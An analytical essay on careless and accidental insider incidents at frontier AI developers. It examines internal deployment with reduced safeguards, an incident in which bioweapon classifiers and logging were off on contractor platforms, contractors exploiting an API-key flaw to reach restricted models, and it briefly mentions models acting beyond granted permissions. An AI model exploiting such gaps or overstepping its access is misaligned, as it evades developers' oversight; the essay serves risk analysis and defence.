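# Negligent and accidental insider incidents at frontier AI developers

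## What the trusted-insider argument claims and what it leaves out

In computer security, an insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems. This includes employees, contractors, suppliers and the outside firms that test a product before its release. An insider incident is harm that results from that access. Studies of security breaches find that careless or mistaken people cause more insider incidents than malicious ones.

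Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Their staff use new models for weeks or months before the public can, sometimes with the protective filters off. A common defense of this, the trusted-insider argument, is that the developer has vetted the people with access and that they mean well. The argument is strong when the concern is spies and thieves, but much weaker when the concern is a well-meaning employee who gets a setting wrong.

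### Three kinds of insider incident

The standard definitions come from two American bodies, the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, which has studied insider cases since 2001, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines an insider as someone who "has or had authorized access to an organization's critical assets", which includes former staff. It defines an insider threat as the potential for that person to use the access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could hurt the organisation. Insider risk combines the likelihood of that happening with its impact. CISA's reference page, *Defining Insider Threats*, uses a slightly broader definition that includes people who have only inside knowledge.

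The first kind of incident is malicious. Gardner and colleagues reserve the word for an insider with "intent to harm", and CISA describes people who act for personal gain or out of a grievance. Requiring intent to harm is slightly too narrow for AI developers. An engineer who copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to help his next employer may not mean to harm anyone, but he knows he has no right to take the file. He should count as malicious because vetting and deterrence are aimed at people like him.

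CISA divides unintentional harm into negligence and accidents. A negligent insider generally knows the rule and ignores it, for example by letting a stranger follow through a secure door or by dismissing reminders to install a security patch. An accidental insider makes an honest error, such as mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. CISA says accidents "cannot be completely prevented", only reduced and mitigated. Enforcement may change the behaviour of someone who knowingly skips a step, but it does little for someone who thought she was following the procedure. In *Our Approach*, MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, objects to calling both groups negligent because the label implies blame and can raise the risk when employers act on it.

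In the third kind, an outsider uses an insider's stolen password or tricks the insider into providing access. Authorities classify these incidents differently. CISA treats clicking on a phishing link (a link in a fraudulent message) as an accident, and guidance from Carnegie Mellon University likewise counts phishing and other social engineering as unintentional insider threat. MITRE puts these insiders in a separate class, the "outsmarted", and the security training body SANS calls them victims in *What Is Your Definition of Insider Threat*. Anyone comparing breach figures must first check how each count classifies phishing, because including it under carelessness produces a larger share of error than counting it separately.

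CISA revised its longer Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026 and added material on AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive but does not assess AI's role in insider incidents more broadly. General guidance like this therefore provides terms for describing errors at an AI developer, but little else.

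### Internal deployment and reduced safeguards

Internal deployment means making an AI system available for use only inside the organisation that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly that definition. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment from development because an internally deployed system is already doing work.

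Developers give new models to staff first partly because they cannot test a model without running it. Evaluation teams look for dangerous abilities, engineers fix faults, and the model changes as they go. The other reason is that staff at frontier developers use their newest models to write code, design experiments and analyse results. Stix and colleagues point out that this automates the work of AI researchers, the scarcest and most valuable labour these companies have, and they also expect competition to encourage companies to keep some systems to themselves.

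The internal period varies in length, and outsiders often do not know how long it lasts. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. The public record shows that outside testers had three weeks of access to GPT-5 before release, though internal use may have started earlier.

Their best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws on its own. An early version was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners because general release could have sped up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. So for at least six weeks, keeping that capability inside the company depended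 in large part on the care of the people with access.

Some of this use runs with reduced safeguards, meaning without the filters and monitoring that ship with the public version. A public model is normally trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers read the traffic and block dangerous exchanges. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone handle a virus learns little if the model refuses, so Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a controlled trial on virology protocols. People outside the company sometimes use models with reduced safeguards too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which followed incidents in test environments that third parties ran, refers to outside organisations that test its pre-release models with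 reduced cyber safeguards.

Internal versions often also have wider permissions. Kwon and Casper list read access to private codebases, write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot has. The same model can therefore be less restrained and have more access inside the developer than outside it.

### The argument in its strongest form

According to Kwon and Casper, a company can tolerate the risk of weaker safeguards in exchange for better performance because it controls the environment and the users "are employees rather than anonymous actors". This is the trusted-insider argument, but it is two outside researchers' account of the companies' reasoning, not a developer's own statement.

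Developers' documents contain parts of the trusted-insider argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists manual vetting of users who are exempt from its classifiers among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. The exemption lifts a safeguard because particular people are trusted, although the report does not confine it to staff. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treats vetting as sufficient, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to either company. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards that withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", and Anthropic as conceding that sophisticated insiders are beyond its current defences.

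Delaney and colleagues supply most of the remaining parts. Their guide, written for developers and regulators, organises the evidence for a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) under means, motive and opportunity. For insiders, evidence on motive includes background checks and records of security violations. Evidence on opportunity includes the number of people at each level of access, logging, and rules that require more than one person to approve a sensitive operation. With contracts and professional norms added, the argument runs:

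1. Only insiders can use an unreleased model or a version with reduced safeguards, and they are few and known by name.
2. The developer vets them before it gives them access.
3. Contracts, professional norms and the prospect of dismissal or prosecution discourage anyone who might feel tempted.
4. The developer logs what insiders do, so it would probably notice misuse and could trace it to a person.
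5. Deliberate misuse by an insider is therefore unlikely, and unlikely to get far.
6. Internal use does serious harm only if someone with access intends it.
7. So internal use is low risk, even with reduced safeguards.

Delaney and colleagues ask only that internal use add no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available systems already pose, which is a weaker standard than zero risk. By that standard, the first five steps are reasonable. One known weakness is that even excellent personnel security may fail to catch foreign agents, but few would dispute that vetting, small numbers of users and logging make deliberate misuse rarer.

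### Where the argument fails

The problem is step 6, the premise that there is no harm without bad intent, which people who use the argument seldom state. The argument needs this premise because steps 1 to 5 are about deliberate misuse, while step 7 is about all internal use. But an engineer can cause harm by mistake, without any motive, and the job already provides the means and the opportunity. A model that misbehaves on its own initiative is another exception, but Delaney and colleagues require a separate safety argument for that.

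To use invented figures, suppose 1,000 people have access to a model, and each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of deliberately misusing it and a one in 1,000 chance of making a serious error. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one deliberate misuse in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1%. The chance of at least one serious error is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000, or about 63%. If better vetting cut each person's chance of deliberate misuse by 90%, the chance of at least one misuse would fall to about 0.1%, but the chance of at least one serious error would still be about 63%.

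Some of the argument's premises also help against error. If the same developer reduces the number of people with access to 100, the chance of a serious error drops to about 10%, because fewer people have fewer chances to make one. Logs can shorten the time before someone notices. Good intent helps afterwards, since a person who wants the company to do well has a reason to report a mistake. But all this depends on the access list being correct and the logs being on, and a wrong setting can undo both.

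According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which describes the company's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had a setting for internal use that turned off its bioweapon classifiers. The setting was also active on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate them. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated some 133 million exchanges there with no blocking. The setting also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so no reviewer saw it. Many of the vendors had no screening that would have stopped even a low-level would-be weapon maker.

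The incident fell well short of the argument's premises. There were many insiders, the vetting was weak and the logging was off. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone at Anthropic meant harm. The flag existed because of the practice of relaxing safeguards for trusted staff.

No known harm followed. Anthropic used a model to screen every message the contractors sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. More than half came from Anthropic's own teams, and nearly all the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately probe a model for weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence, but it depends on how well the model can spot a bad transcript. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. Still, it raised its estimate of the risk its models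 had posed in February from very low to low. The February assessment had not considered the contractor platforms, and Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Writing on internal deployment has mostly focused on risks other than staff error. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by the model-evaluation organisation METR, lists theft, misuse by employees and AI systems with unintended goals as the dangers of possessing or using a powerful model internally, but not staff error. The insider category in Delaney and colleagues' guide covers people who misuse, steal or maliciously modify models. They do want developers to report breaches of security rules "whether or not malicious intent was established", which would include a good deal of negligence, but they treat those reports as evidence about motive. Kwon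 and Casper come closer to addressing staff error when they note that an employee could turn an internal system toward harmful goals "inadvertently (via poorly-designed prompts)". Anthropic now says it is building controls to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations", which it would have no reason to do if it believed step 6.

Building a weapon or attacking a power grid takes sustained effort, and most mistakes at a software company do little harm. But the intent can come from an outsider who finds what an employee left open, or from a capable model that acts on permissions an employee should not have granted. A defender of the argument overlooks these cases by falling back on a weaker version of that step, in which errors happen but do not end in catastrophe because nobody is steering them there. The same Anthropic report, as The Next Web relates it, describes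 a few contractors who acted deliberately but depended on a flaw to obtain an API key, a secret string that lets its holder use a service as the account owner. They reached models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks these included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers.

Whether the weaker version holds is an empirical question. The answer depends on the two quantities in CERT's definition of insider risk, which here are how common serious errors are among vetted, well-meaning people (likelihood) and how much harm such an error could do if it exposed a frontier model (impact).

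## Counting careless and malicious insider incidents

Evidence on how often insiders cause harm comes from surveys of companies, collections of investigated breaches, and notices that organisations must by law send to a regulator. In all of these, careless or mistaken people outnumber malicious ones. The ratio ranges from about two to one to about seven to one, partly because the compilers draw the line between carelessness and malice in different places. Carelessness also appears to cost companies more in total, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

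### The Ponemon survey

The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) is the seventh in a series of studies that the research firm began in 2016. Its researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations and analysed 7,490 incidents. DTEX, which sells software for monitoring employees' behaviour, sponsored the study. According to DTEX's press release, *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), the two-month survey ended in September 2025. Every organisation in the sample had already suffered at least one material event caused by an insider.

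*Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) defines an insider incident as one that diminishes an organisation's core data, networks or systems. It includes attacks by outsiders who log in with an employee's stolen credentials, so it has a third class alongside negligence and malice. The negligent class also covers accidental insiders.

| Class | Incidents per organisation per year | Average cost of each | Yearly cost | Share of incidents | Share of cost |
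|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent or mistaken | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million | 54% | 53% |
| Malicious | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million | 25% | 24% |
| Credential theft | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million | 21% | 23% |
| Total | 25.4 | about $766,000 | $19.5 million | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns show shares calculated from the other figures, because published sources disagree about what the percentages measure. For negligence, 13.8 of 25.4 incidents is 54%, and $10.3 million of $19.5 million is 53%. The Ponemon Institute's own summary gives 53%, 27% and 20% as shares of incidents, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* gives them as shares of cost. Negligence accounts for slightly over half of both incidents and cost, but 27% is too high for malice on either measure.

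The summary also gives $4.7 million as the average cost of a malicious incident, when it is the yearly cost of 6.3 of them. In addition, 7,490 incidents across 354 organisations is an average of 21 each, not 25.4. The percentages may describe the 7,490 incidents and the averages some adjusted count. That would explain both this mismatch and the one between the percentages and the averages, but neither the summary nor the press release mentions an adjustment. These discrepancies don't change the order of the three classes, but they are a reason not to rely on the decimals.

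How stolen credentials are counted matters more. If every credential theft in the survey began with a phishing link, CISA would count them all as accidents, and carelessness would account for 75% of incidents. Without credential thefts, the share is 69%, or 2.2 careless incidents for each malicious one. The second figure is better for judging the trusted-insider argument because it excludes cases where the malicious intent was an outsider's.

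### Why the cost figures are weaker than the counts

In the Ponemon data, the costs of a malicious incident and a careless one differ by only $4,982, or less than 1%. This is probably because the institute mainly counts the cost of dealing with an incident: monitoring, investigation, escalation, response, containment, later analysis and repair. Containment alone averages $247,587, about a third of the total. Technology makes up 30%, including licences and the amortised value of software and hardware. A company has to pay for much of this whatever the insider intended. The total also includes lost revenue, but none of the listed items covers the value of a stolen secret.

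Negligence therefore costs more per year only because it happens more often. If malicious incidents cost $1.6 million each on average, 2.2 times the Ponemon survey's figure, the two yearly totals would be equal. IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach* report, as cited by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026), gives an average of $4.92 million per malicious insider incident, 6.6 times the Ponemon figure. At that average, 6.3 malicious incidents a year would cost $31 million, three times as much as negligence. This surely overstates the cost of malicious incidents, since IBM studies data breaches and many of the 6.3 incidents are probably less serious. Still, which category costs more per year depends on which reasonable source is used, so the comparison can't support a strong conclusion.

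Averages are also a poor guide to losses of this kind. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examined 38,181 US cyber insurance claims with recorded losses. The median loss was about $83,000, but a few very large claims pulled the average into seven figures, at least twelve times the median. Verizon withheld the exact average so that nobody would quote it. The claims cover only insured losses, and Verizon does not divide them into error and malice, so they cannot show which is more expensive. They do show how much a survey average can depend on whether the sample happens to include a few very expensive cases.

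### What Verizon's "human element" covers

Verizon also publishes a yearly count of breaches, based on recorded cases rather than interviews. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, supplied by almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, law enforcement agencies and insurers. More than 22,000 of these incidents were breaches, which Verizon defines as the confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised.

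A "human element" was present in 62% of these breaches, up slightly from 60% the year before. Verizon uses the term for much more than breaches that employees caused by mistake. It covers breaches to which a person contributed unintentionally, including by believing a fraudulent email or a caller posing as the IT help desk. In the 2025 edition's breakdown it also included credential abuse, where an attacker logs in with a stolen password. The employee may have given that password away, or an earlier breach at another company may have exposed it, possibly without any carelessness by the employee.

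The categories that describe insiders are far smaller:

- Errors caused 1,750 breaches, about 8% of the total. The most common were sending data to the wrong recipient, misconfiguring a system and losing a device or document.
- Privilege misuse, where someone uses their access for a purpose the employer did not intend, caused 766 breaches, about 3%.
- Internal actors of any kind appeared in 12% of breaches, down from 18% the year before.

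Errors therefore make up only about one in eight of the breaches with a human element, so citing the 62% figure as evidence of insider carelessness overstates it roughly eightfold.

Verizon counted 1,750 errors and 766 cases of misuse, a ratio of 2.3 to 1, which is almost the same as the 2.2 to 1 in the Ponemon survey. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two studies classify rule-breaking differently. The Ponemon Institute treats an employee who breaks a security policy to save time as negligent, while Verizon counts the same employee under misuse. Verizon's example is someone who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Convenience was the motive in 60% of misuse breaches, financial gain in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each.

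People who break a rule for convenience are negligent rather than malicious. Reclassifying 60% of the 766 misuse breaches as careless gives about 2,210 careless breaches and 306 malicious ones, or 7.2 to 1. This ratio is rough because Verizon leaves unknown values out of its percentages. It recorded the culprit's job for only 89 of the misuse breaches, so the percentages for motive may be based on a similarly small number. People caught with company files in a private account also have good reason to say they only wanted to work from home. Still, the correction is probably in the right direction, and counting all misuse as malicious will understate the share of careless breaches.

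Errors fell from 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, while misuse fell from 8% to 7% to 3%. Verizon has been collecting more data in bulk from ransomware, extortion and espionage campaigns, which increases the total number of breaches, so the falling share of errors does not mean that employees became more careful. The ratio of errors to misuse is a better guide, because extra cases of outside attack do not affect it. Errors outnumbered misuse in all three editions, by about 3.1 to 1 in 2024, 1.7 to 1 in 2025 and 2.3 to 1 in 2026.

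### Counts from regulators

Regulators have no security product to sell, and organisations with a legal duty to report to them cannot opt out. In Australia, businesses and government agencies covered by the Privacy Act must notify the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) of any data breach likely to cause someone serious harm. OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* (2026) reports 1,205 notifications in 2025, of which 716 were for malicious or criminal breaches.

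IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs* (2026) reports 670 notifications for the second half of the year, including 405 malicious or criminal attacks and 194 cases of human error. These figures are consistent with the claim that carelessness dominates insider incidents, because most of the attackers were outsiders. Only 34 notifications concerned a rogue employee or other insider threat, so human error outnumbered malicious insiders by 5.7 to 1.

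Human error looked similar in the first half of 2025, when it accounted for 193 of 532 notifications, according to Bright Law's *Privacy Notifiable Data Breach dashboard*. Emails sent to the wrong recipient made up 44% of these errors and unintended release or publication made up 22%, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *OAIC's Notifiable Data Breaches statistic dashboard*.

Public bodies in New South Wales report to a separate state regulator, the Information and Privacy Commission (IPC). IPC NSW's *MNDB Scheme Data Snapshot* (2026) covers 87 notifications from the second half of 2025. Human error contributed to 87% of them and a criminal or malicious attack to 24%, as some breaches had more than one cause. The sample is small, but even if insiders had carried out all the attacks, human error would still have contributed to more than three times as many breaches as malicious insiders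 did.

However, these regulators count only breaches of personal data, which overstates the share of incidents caused by error. In Verizon's dataset, 98% of error breaches exposed personal data, compared with 60% of misuse breaches. Malicious insiders more often take something else, such as trade secrets. If the same proportions held in Australia, the 194 errors would imply a total of about 198 error breaches, and the 34 insider cases a total of about 57. The ratio of errors to insider cases would then fall from 5.7 to about 3.5.

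As the 98% figure indicates, very few of Verizon's errors involve source code, designs or research, though employees surely expose these by mistake too. This is probably because privacy law forces companies to disclose a leaked customer list, while a company that leaks its own secrets can often keep quiet. For AI developers, this means the counts are worst at capturing errors such as an engineer exposing a model's weights.

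### Could hidden malice reverse the ranking?

All these figures depend on what comes to light. Suppose that *E* careless and *M* malicious incidents really happen, and that a fraction *e* of the careless ones and *m* of the malicious ones ever reach the count. The recorded ratio is then (*e* × *E*) / (*m* × *M*), so the true ratio is

*E* / *M* = recorded ratio × (*m* / *e*).

If a malicious incident is half as likely as a careless one to be counted, the true ratio of careless to malicious incidents is half the recorded one. Malicious incidents actually outnumber careless ones only if *m* / *e* is below one divided by the recorded ratio. The last column of the table gives that threshold for each source.

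| Source | Careless | Malicious | Ratio | Malice leads if its chance of being counted, relative to carelessness, is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute, incidents per organisation per year | 13.8 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Verizon, errors against all misuse | 1,750 | 766 | 2.3 | 44% |
| Verizon, with convenience cases counted as careless | about 2,210 | about 306 | 7.2 | 14% |
| OAIC notifications, second half of 2025, from IDM | 194 | 34 | 5.7 | 18% |

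Many malicious acts probably stay hidden. A malicious insider uses access that the employer granted, so the theft can look like ordinary work. Ponemon considers malicious insiders harder to detect than outside attackers. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of people with sensitive access when they leave, and reports that this simple check has uncovered numerous breaches in its data. Companies that do not check presumably miss similar cases. Verizon also attributes part of the recent fall in misuse to changes in who contributes its data and in how well those contributors can detect malicious insiders. All of this makes carelessness look more dominant than it is.

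Unreported errors have the opposite effect, and there are many of them. Verizon separately analysed alerts from data loss prevention software, which flags files going where company policy forbids. Its breakdown of non-malicious insider alerts covers about 4.3 million events, compared with 1,750 breaches caused by errors. The ratio means little, because the two numbers come from different sets of organisations and most of the alerts probably involved no harm, but clearly only a tiny fraction of careless acts become recorded breaches. Some harmful errors also go unnoticed. Outside security researchers find most of the misconfigured data stores in Verizon's count, and nobody knows how often someone malicious had already copied the data.

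Memory probably adds to this in the Ponemon survey, because security staff looking back over a year are more likely to remember a colleague who was fired for stealing files than one who sent a spreadsheet to the wrong address. On the other hand, when nobody can establish intent, an investigator may well classify the incident as negligent, since negligence is easier to prove and less likely to end in a lawsuit. No one has measured the size of either effect.

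The choice of organisations probably affects the totals more than the ranking. Leaving out companies with no insider incidents makes 25 incidents a year look more typical than it is. But if careless and malicious incidents occur independently and at similar rates across companies, this raises both averages by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. The sponsor's interest probably also affects the totals more. DTEX gains if insider risk looks large and expensive, and the study credits behaviour analytics, which DTEX sells, with saving $5.1 million. DTEX has less reason to care how the total divides between careless and malicious incidents, since it sells the same monitoring for both. It is also one of Verizon's many research partners, so Verizon's study is not completely independent of this one, and the regulators' counts are a better check.

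Nobody has measured *m* or *e*. For everyday errors *e* must be very small, so carelessness almost certainly leads by more than any of these ratios. Serious incidents are less certain. A person who receives someone else's medical file often reports it, while a thief tries not to be found, so *m* / *e* could well be below one. It could even be below 46%, which would reverse the Ponemon ranking. A ratio below 14% or 18% is much harder to believe, because careless incidents would have to be at least five times as likely as malicious ones to come to light. The evidence therefore still supports the claim that carelessness causes more insider incidents, though more strongly for incidents in general than for serious ones.

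### Applying the ratio to a frontier developer

None of these sources counts frontier developers separately, and their rates cannot be applied to those developers. The figure of 25 incidents a year comes from companies with anything from a few hundred to more than 75,000 staff, all of which had already had an insider problem. Verizon's share of breaches with an internal actor runs from 5% in manufacturing to 22% in education, and Verizon warns that differences in reporting rules explain some of that spread. In an appendix to Verizon's report, Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber risk expert, adds that all its percentages describe organisations that suffered a breach, noticed it and had it reported, not any organisation's chance of having one.

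The ratio is more useful, because it limits how much vetting could prevent. Suppose a company with the Ponemon mix of incidents could screen out every malicious insider without changing anything else. It would prevent 6.3 of its 20.1 careless and malicious incidents, or 31%. With the Australian mix it would prevent 15%. Both shares are far higher than in the invented example earlier, which had a hundred errors per deliberate misuse, so vetting is well worth having. But even if counting hidden malice made malicious incidents as common as careless ones, perfect vetting would still leave half of the total.

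## Classifying errors by AI staff as slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Vetting can only prevent incidents that someone intends. Unintended incidents have several causes, and a measure that works against one kind of error can be useless against another. Safety researchers most often use the classification that the British psychologist James Reason set out in *Human Error* (1990).

### Reason's four classes and Rasmussen's three levels

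James Reason separated errors from violations. Someone who commits a violation breaks a rule on purpose but means no harm, while someone who makes an error is trying to do the right thing. Errors can be slips, lapses or mistakes. In a slip, the person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly. In a lapse, she forgets a step. In a mistake, she does exactly what she planned, but the plan is wrong.

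Reason built his scheme on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer. According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), Rasmussen had designed a control room for a nuclear reactor and studied how technicians debugged electronic circuits. Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguishes three levels of performance. At the skill-based level, people perform practised actions, such as typing a familiar command, without conscious control. At the rule-based level, they recognise a situation and apply a procedure they have learned. At the knowledge-based level, they face an unfamiliar situation that no procedure fits, so they have to work out a goal, choose a plan and see whether it works.

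Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, and mistakes occur at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. Johnson, in *Rasmussen*, lists misreading the situation and applying the wrong rule as typical rule-based errors, and incomplete or incorrect knowledge as a typical knowledge-based one. Staff at a frontier developer probably spend more time at the knowledge-based level than reactor operators do, because nobody has run their newest model before. Procedures written for the previous model may not fit it.

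### What prevents each class

Suppose an engineer launches tests of an unreleased model fifty times a week, and one evening she types the flag for the public server instead of the internal one. This is a slip, an error that comes with expertise because people stop paying attention to actions they have practised. Training would do little to prevent it, since she already knows the difference between the flags. A command that makes the two options hard to confuse would do more. Aerossurance's *James Reason's 12 Principles of Error Management* quotes the UK Civil Aviation Authority making a similar point about aircraft maintenance, that training in human factors is not enough on its own to minimise error.

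An engineer who issues an API key to an outside tester for two weeks may move to another project and forget to revoke it. The lapse has no visible effect, so nothing reminds him. Errors of this sort tend to come at the end of a job. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, report that up to three-quarters of undetected errors in setting valves, switches and similar equipment occurred when staff were returning it to its normal state. Staff were also less likely to get an independent check at that stage. A key that expires automatically is the better safeguard, but reminders and checklists also help with lapses, because the person is willing to do the step and has only forgotten it.

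Mistakes are harder to catch. A researcher might run a coding agent in a sandbox that she believes is offline, when it actually allows traffic to a software download site. Every step she takes is correct given what she believes. She would tick "sandbox is offline" on a checklist in good faith, and a colleague with the same belief would approve her plan. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's warning that "mistakes can pass unnoticed for long periods" and can remain open to debate even after someone detects them. Training helps if it corrects the false belief, but whoever writes the training may share that belief, so testing what the sandbox allows is more reliable.

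Violations need a different remedy, because the person already knows the rule. For example, a team lead with a release due on Friday might merge a change to the access controls without the second review that company policy requires. Reminding him of the policy would not relieve the pressure of the deadline. Penalties may not be enough either. At one plant that Swain and Guttmann describe, managers required technicians to follow written procedures step by step and docked the pay of offenders, yet skilled technicians barely looked at the procedures. The problem eased only when someone rewrote the procedures to cut the excess words. This is one anecdote, but it suggests asking why a rule is inconvenient before enforcing it more strictly.

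A violation that causes no harm also makes the next one easier. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket boosters' seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem acceptable. By the night before the 1986 launch, those urging caution had to prove that the flight was unsafe.

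*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier developers face the same conditions, including intense competition and a habit of treating uneventful releases as evidence of safety. It stresses that this drift happens through following rules rather than breaking them. Once a whole team has stopped doing second reviews, skipping one no longer feels like a violation, and a company that counts only departures from its current rules will miss the problem.

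Their argument is conceptual, and they acknowledge that looser safety policies could also result from companies learning through experience. They propose a partial test using successive versions of those policies. Changes that follow new safety information probably reflect learning, while changes that follow competitors' moves probably reflect declining standards.

### Latent conditions and the Swiss cheese model

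None of these invented errors would do much damage by itself. The command accepted a public destination for a private model, the key had no expiry date, and the system let the team lead merge without a review. Reason called such flaws in design, defaults or procedure latent conditions. They go unnoticed until an ordinary error triggers them, and the people who created them may have left long before. Barkett and colleagues describe one in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave faulty data, the software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and two aircraft crashed.

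Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up and let an error through. If three defences each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a million. But failures often have a shared cause. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a technician who uses the same test equipment to calibrate three instruments. They estimate a 1% chance that he sets up the equipment wrongly, which would spoil all three calibrations, and a 10% chance that he does not become suspicious when a second instrument seems to need adjusting. The chance of three bad calibrations is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher than if the errors were independent.

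Anthropic's contractor incident had a similar structure, since one setting turned off both the bioweapon classifiers and the logging of flagged traffic. Anyone who had counted the classifiers and the logging as separate defences would have overestimated the protection.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) groups the Swiss cheese model with older models that assume failure is random, and argues that risk depends on how the parts of a system interact. This criticism is a little unfair to Reason, who traced latent conditions to decisions by managers and designers, but it is fair to anyone who multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards without checking what they have in common.

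Another common objection is that the model is better for describing past accidents than for predicting new ones. Once investigators know the path an accident took, they can find a hole in every defence along it. Beforehand, a company has thousands of small flaws, most of which will never matter, and it can't use the model to tell which ones will line up. Barkett and colleagues concede a similar weakness in their own framework, whose full evidence "only ever exists after the failure it predicts". The objection is sound, and the model is unsuitable for estimating the chance of an accident. It can still prompt engineers to check in advance whether any single error would disable two defences at once.

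### Where negligence fits

Under CISA's definitions, violations are negligent, while slips and most lapses are accidental. Mistakes can be either, because negligence includes ignoring a risk that a person should have known about. The researcher with the wrong belief about her sandbox is an accidental insider if the documentation was wrong, but a negligent one if she ignored a warning in it. If the warning was on page 40 of a rarely read manual, whether she was negligent depends on how much of it her employer could reasonably expect her to read.

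*OntoPret* (2025), a framework for software that interprets human behaviour, treats telling a slip from a deliberate violation as crucial to responding appropriately, but system logs often can't show the difference. A change merged without review can leave the same record whether the team lead forgot the review or deliberately skipped it. Investigators have to ask him, and he has an obvious reason to say he forgot.

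Aviation and health care have tried to address this with a "just culture", in which staff who report honest errors go unpunished but reckless conduct still leads to discipline. Reason supported the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), arguing that people will not report errors if they expect punishment. He recommended using a substitution test to judge whether a colleague with the same training would have acted the same way in the same situation. If so, punishing or replacing the person will probably not prevent a repeat.

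The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, the best-known critic, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that there is no clear line between honest error and culpable conduct for investigators to discover. Someone has to draw one, so it matters who has that power. Often it is the employer, which may prefer to blame an individual rather than its own deadlines. In hindsight, the same act also looks more careless after a disaster than after a near miss. The substitution test works badly where breaking the rules has become normal. If everyone on a team skips reviews, the test clears them all, because any colleague would have done the same.

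Giving up blame entirely also has a drawback, since a few people do knowingly risk other people's safety. Barkett and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by recommending anonymous, no-fault incident reports, modelled on a US aviation scheme, to get information to people who can analyse it. An AI developer could adopt such a scheme without first deciding who was negligent. If it punishes errors instead, staff may report fewer errors without making fewer, and the company would then look safer than it is.

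### How many errors get past a checker

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make errors in technical systems. Swain and Guttmann's handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets out the field's best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). They use 0.003 as a general probability of error for a single action.

Suppose a developer has 500 staff who each take 20 consequential actions a day, such as changing a permission or launching a training job, on 250 days a year. At 0.003 errors per action, they would make 7,500 errors in 2.5 million actions each year. The staffing and activity figures are invented, and the error rate comes from work such as reading instruments in power plants, so the real number could easily be ten times lower or higher. Most of the errors would be harmless, or the person would fix them within a minute.

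Now suppose a second person checks every action. Swain and Guttmann estimate that someone who checks another's work with a checklist or written procedure has a 10% chance of missing an error. That leaves 750 errors if the checker's failures are independent of the original ones, but they often aren't. A checker who trusts a colleague expects the work to be right and may overlook an obvious error, and an instruction that misled one of them may mislead both.

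THERP handles this with a set of formulas for different levels of dependence. If *p* is the chance that an independent checker misses an error, the chance under moderate dependence is

(1 + 6*p*) / 7.

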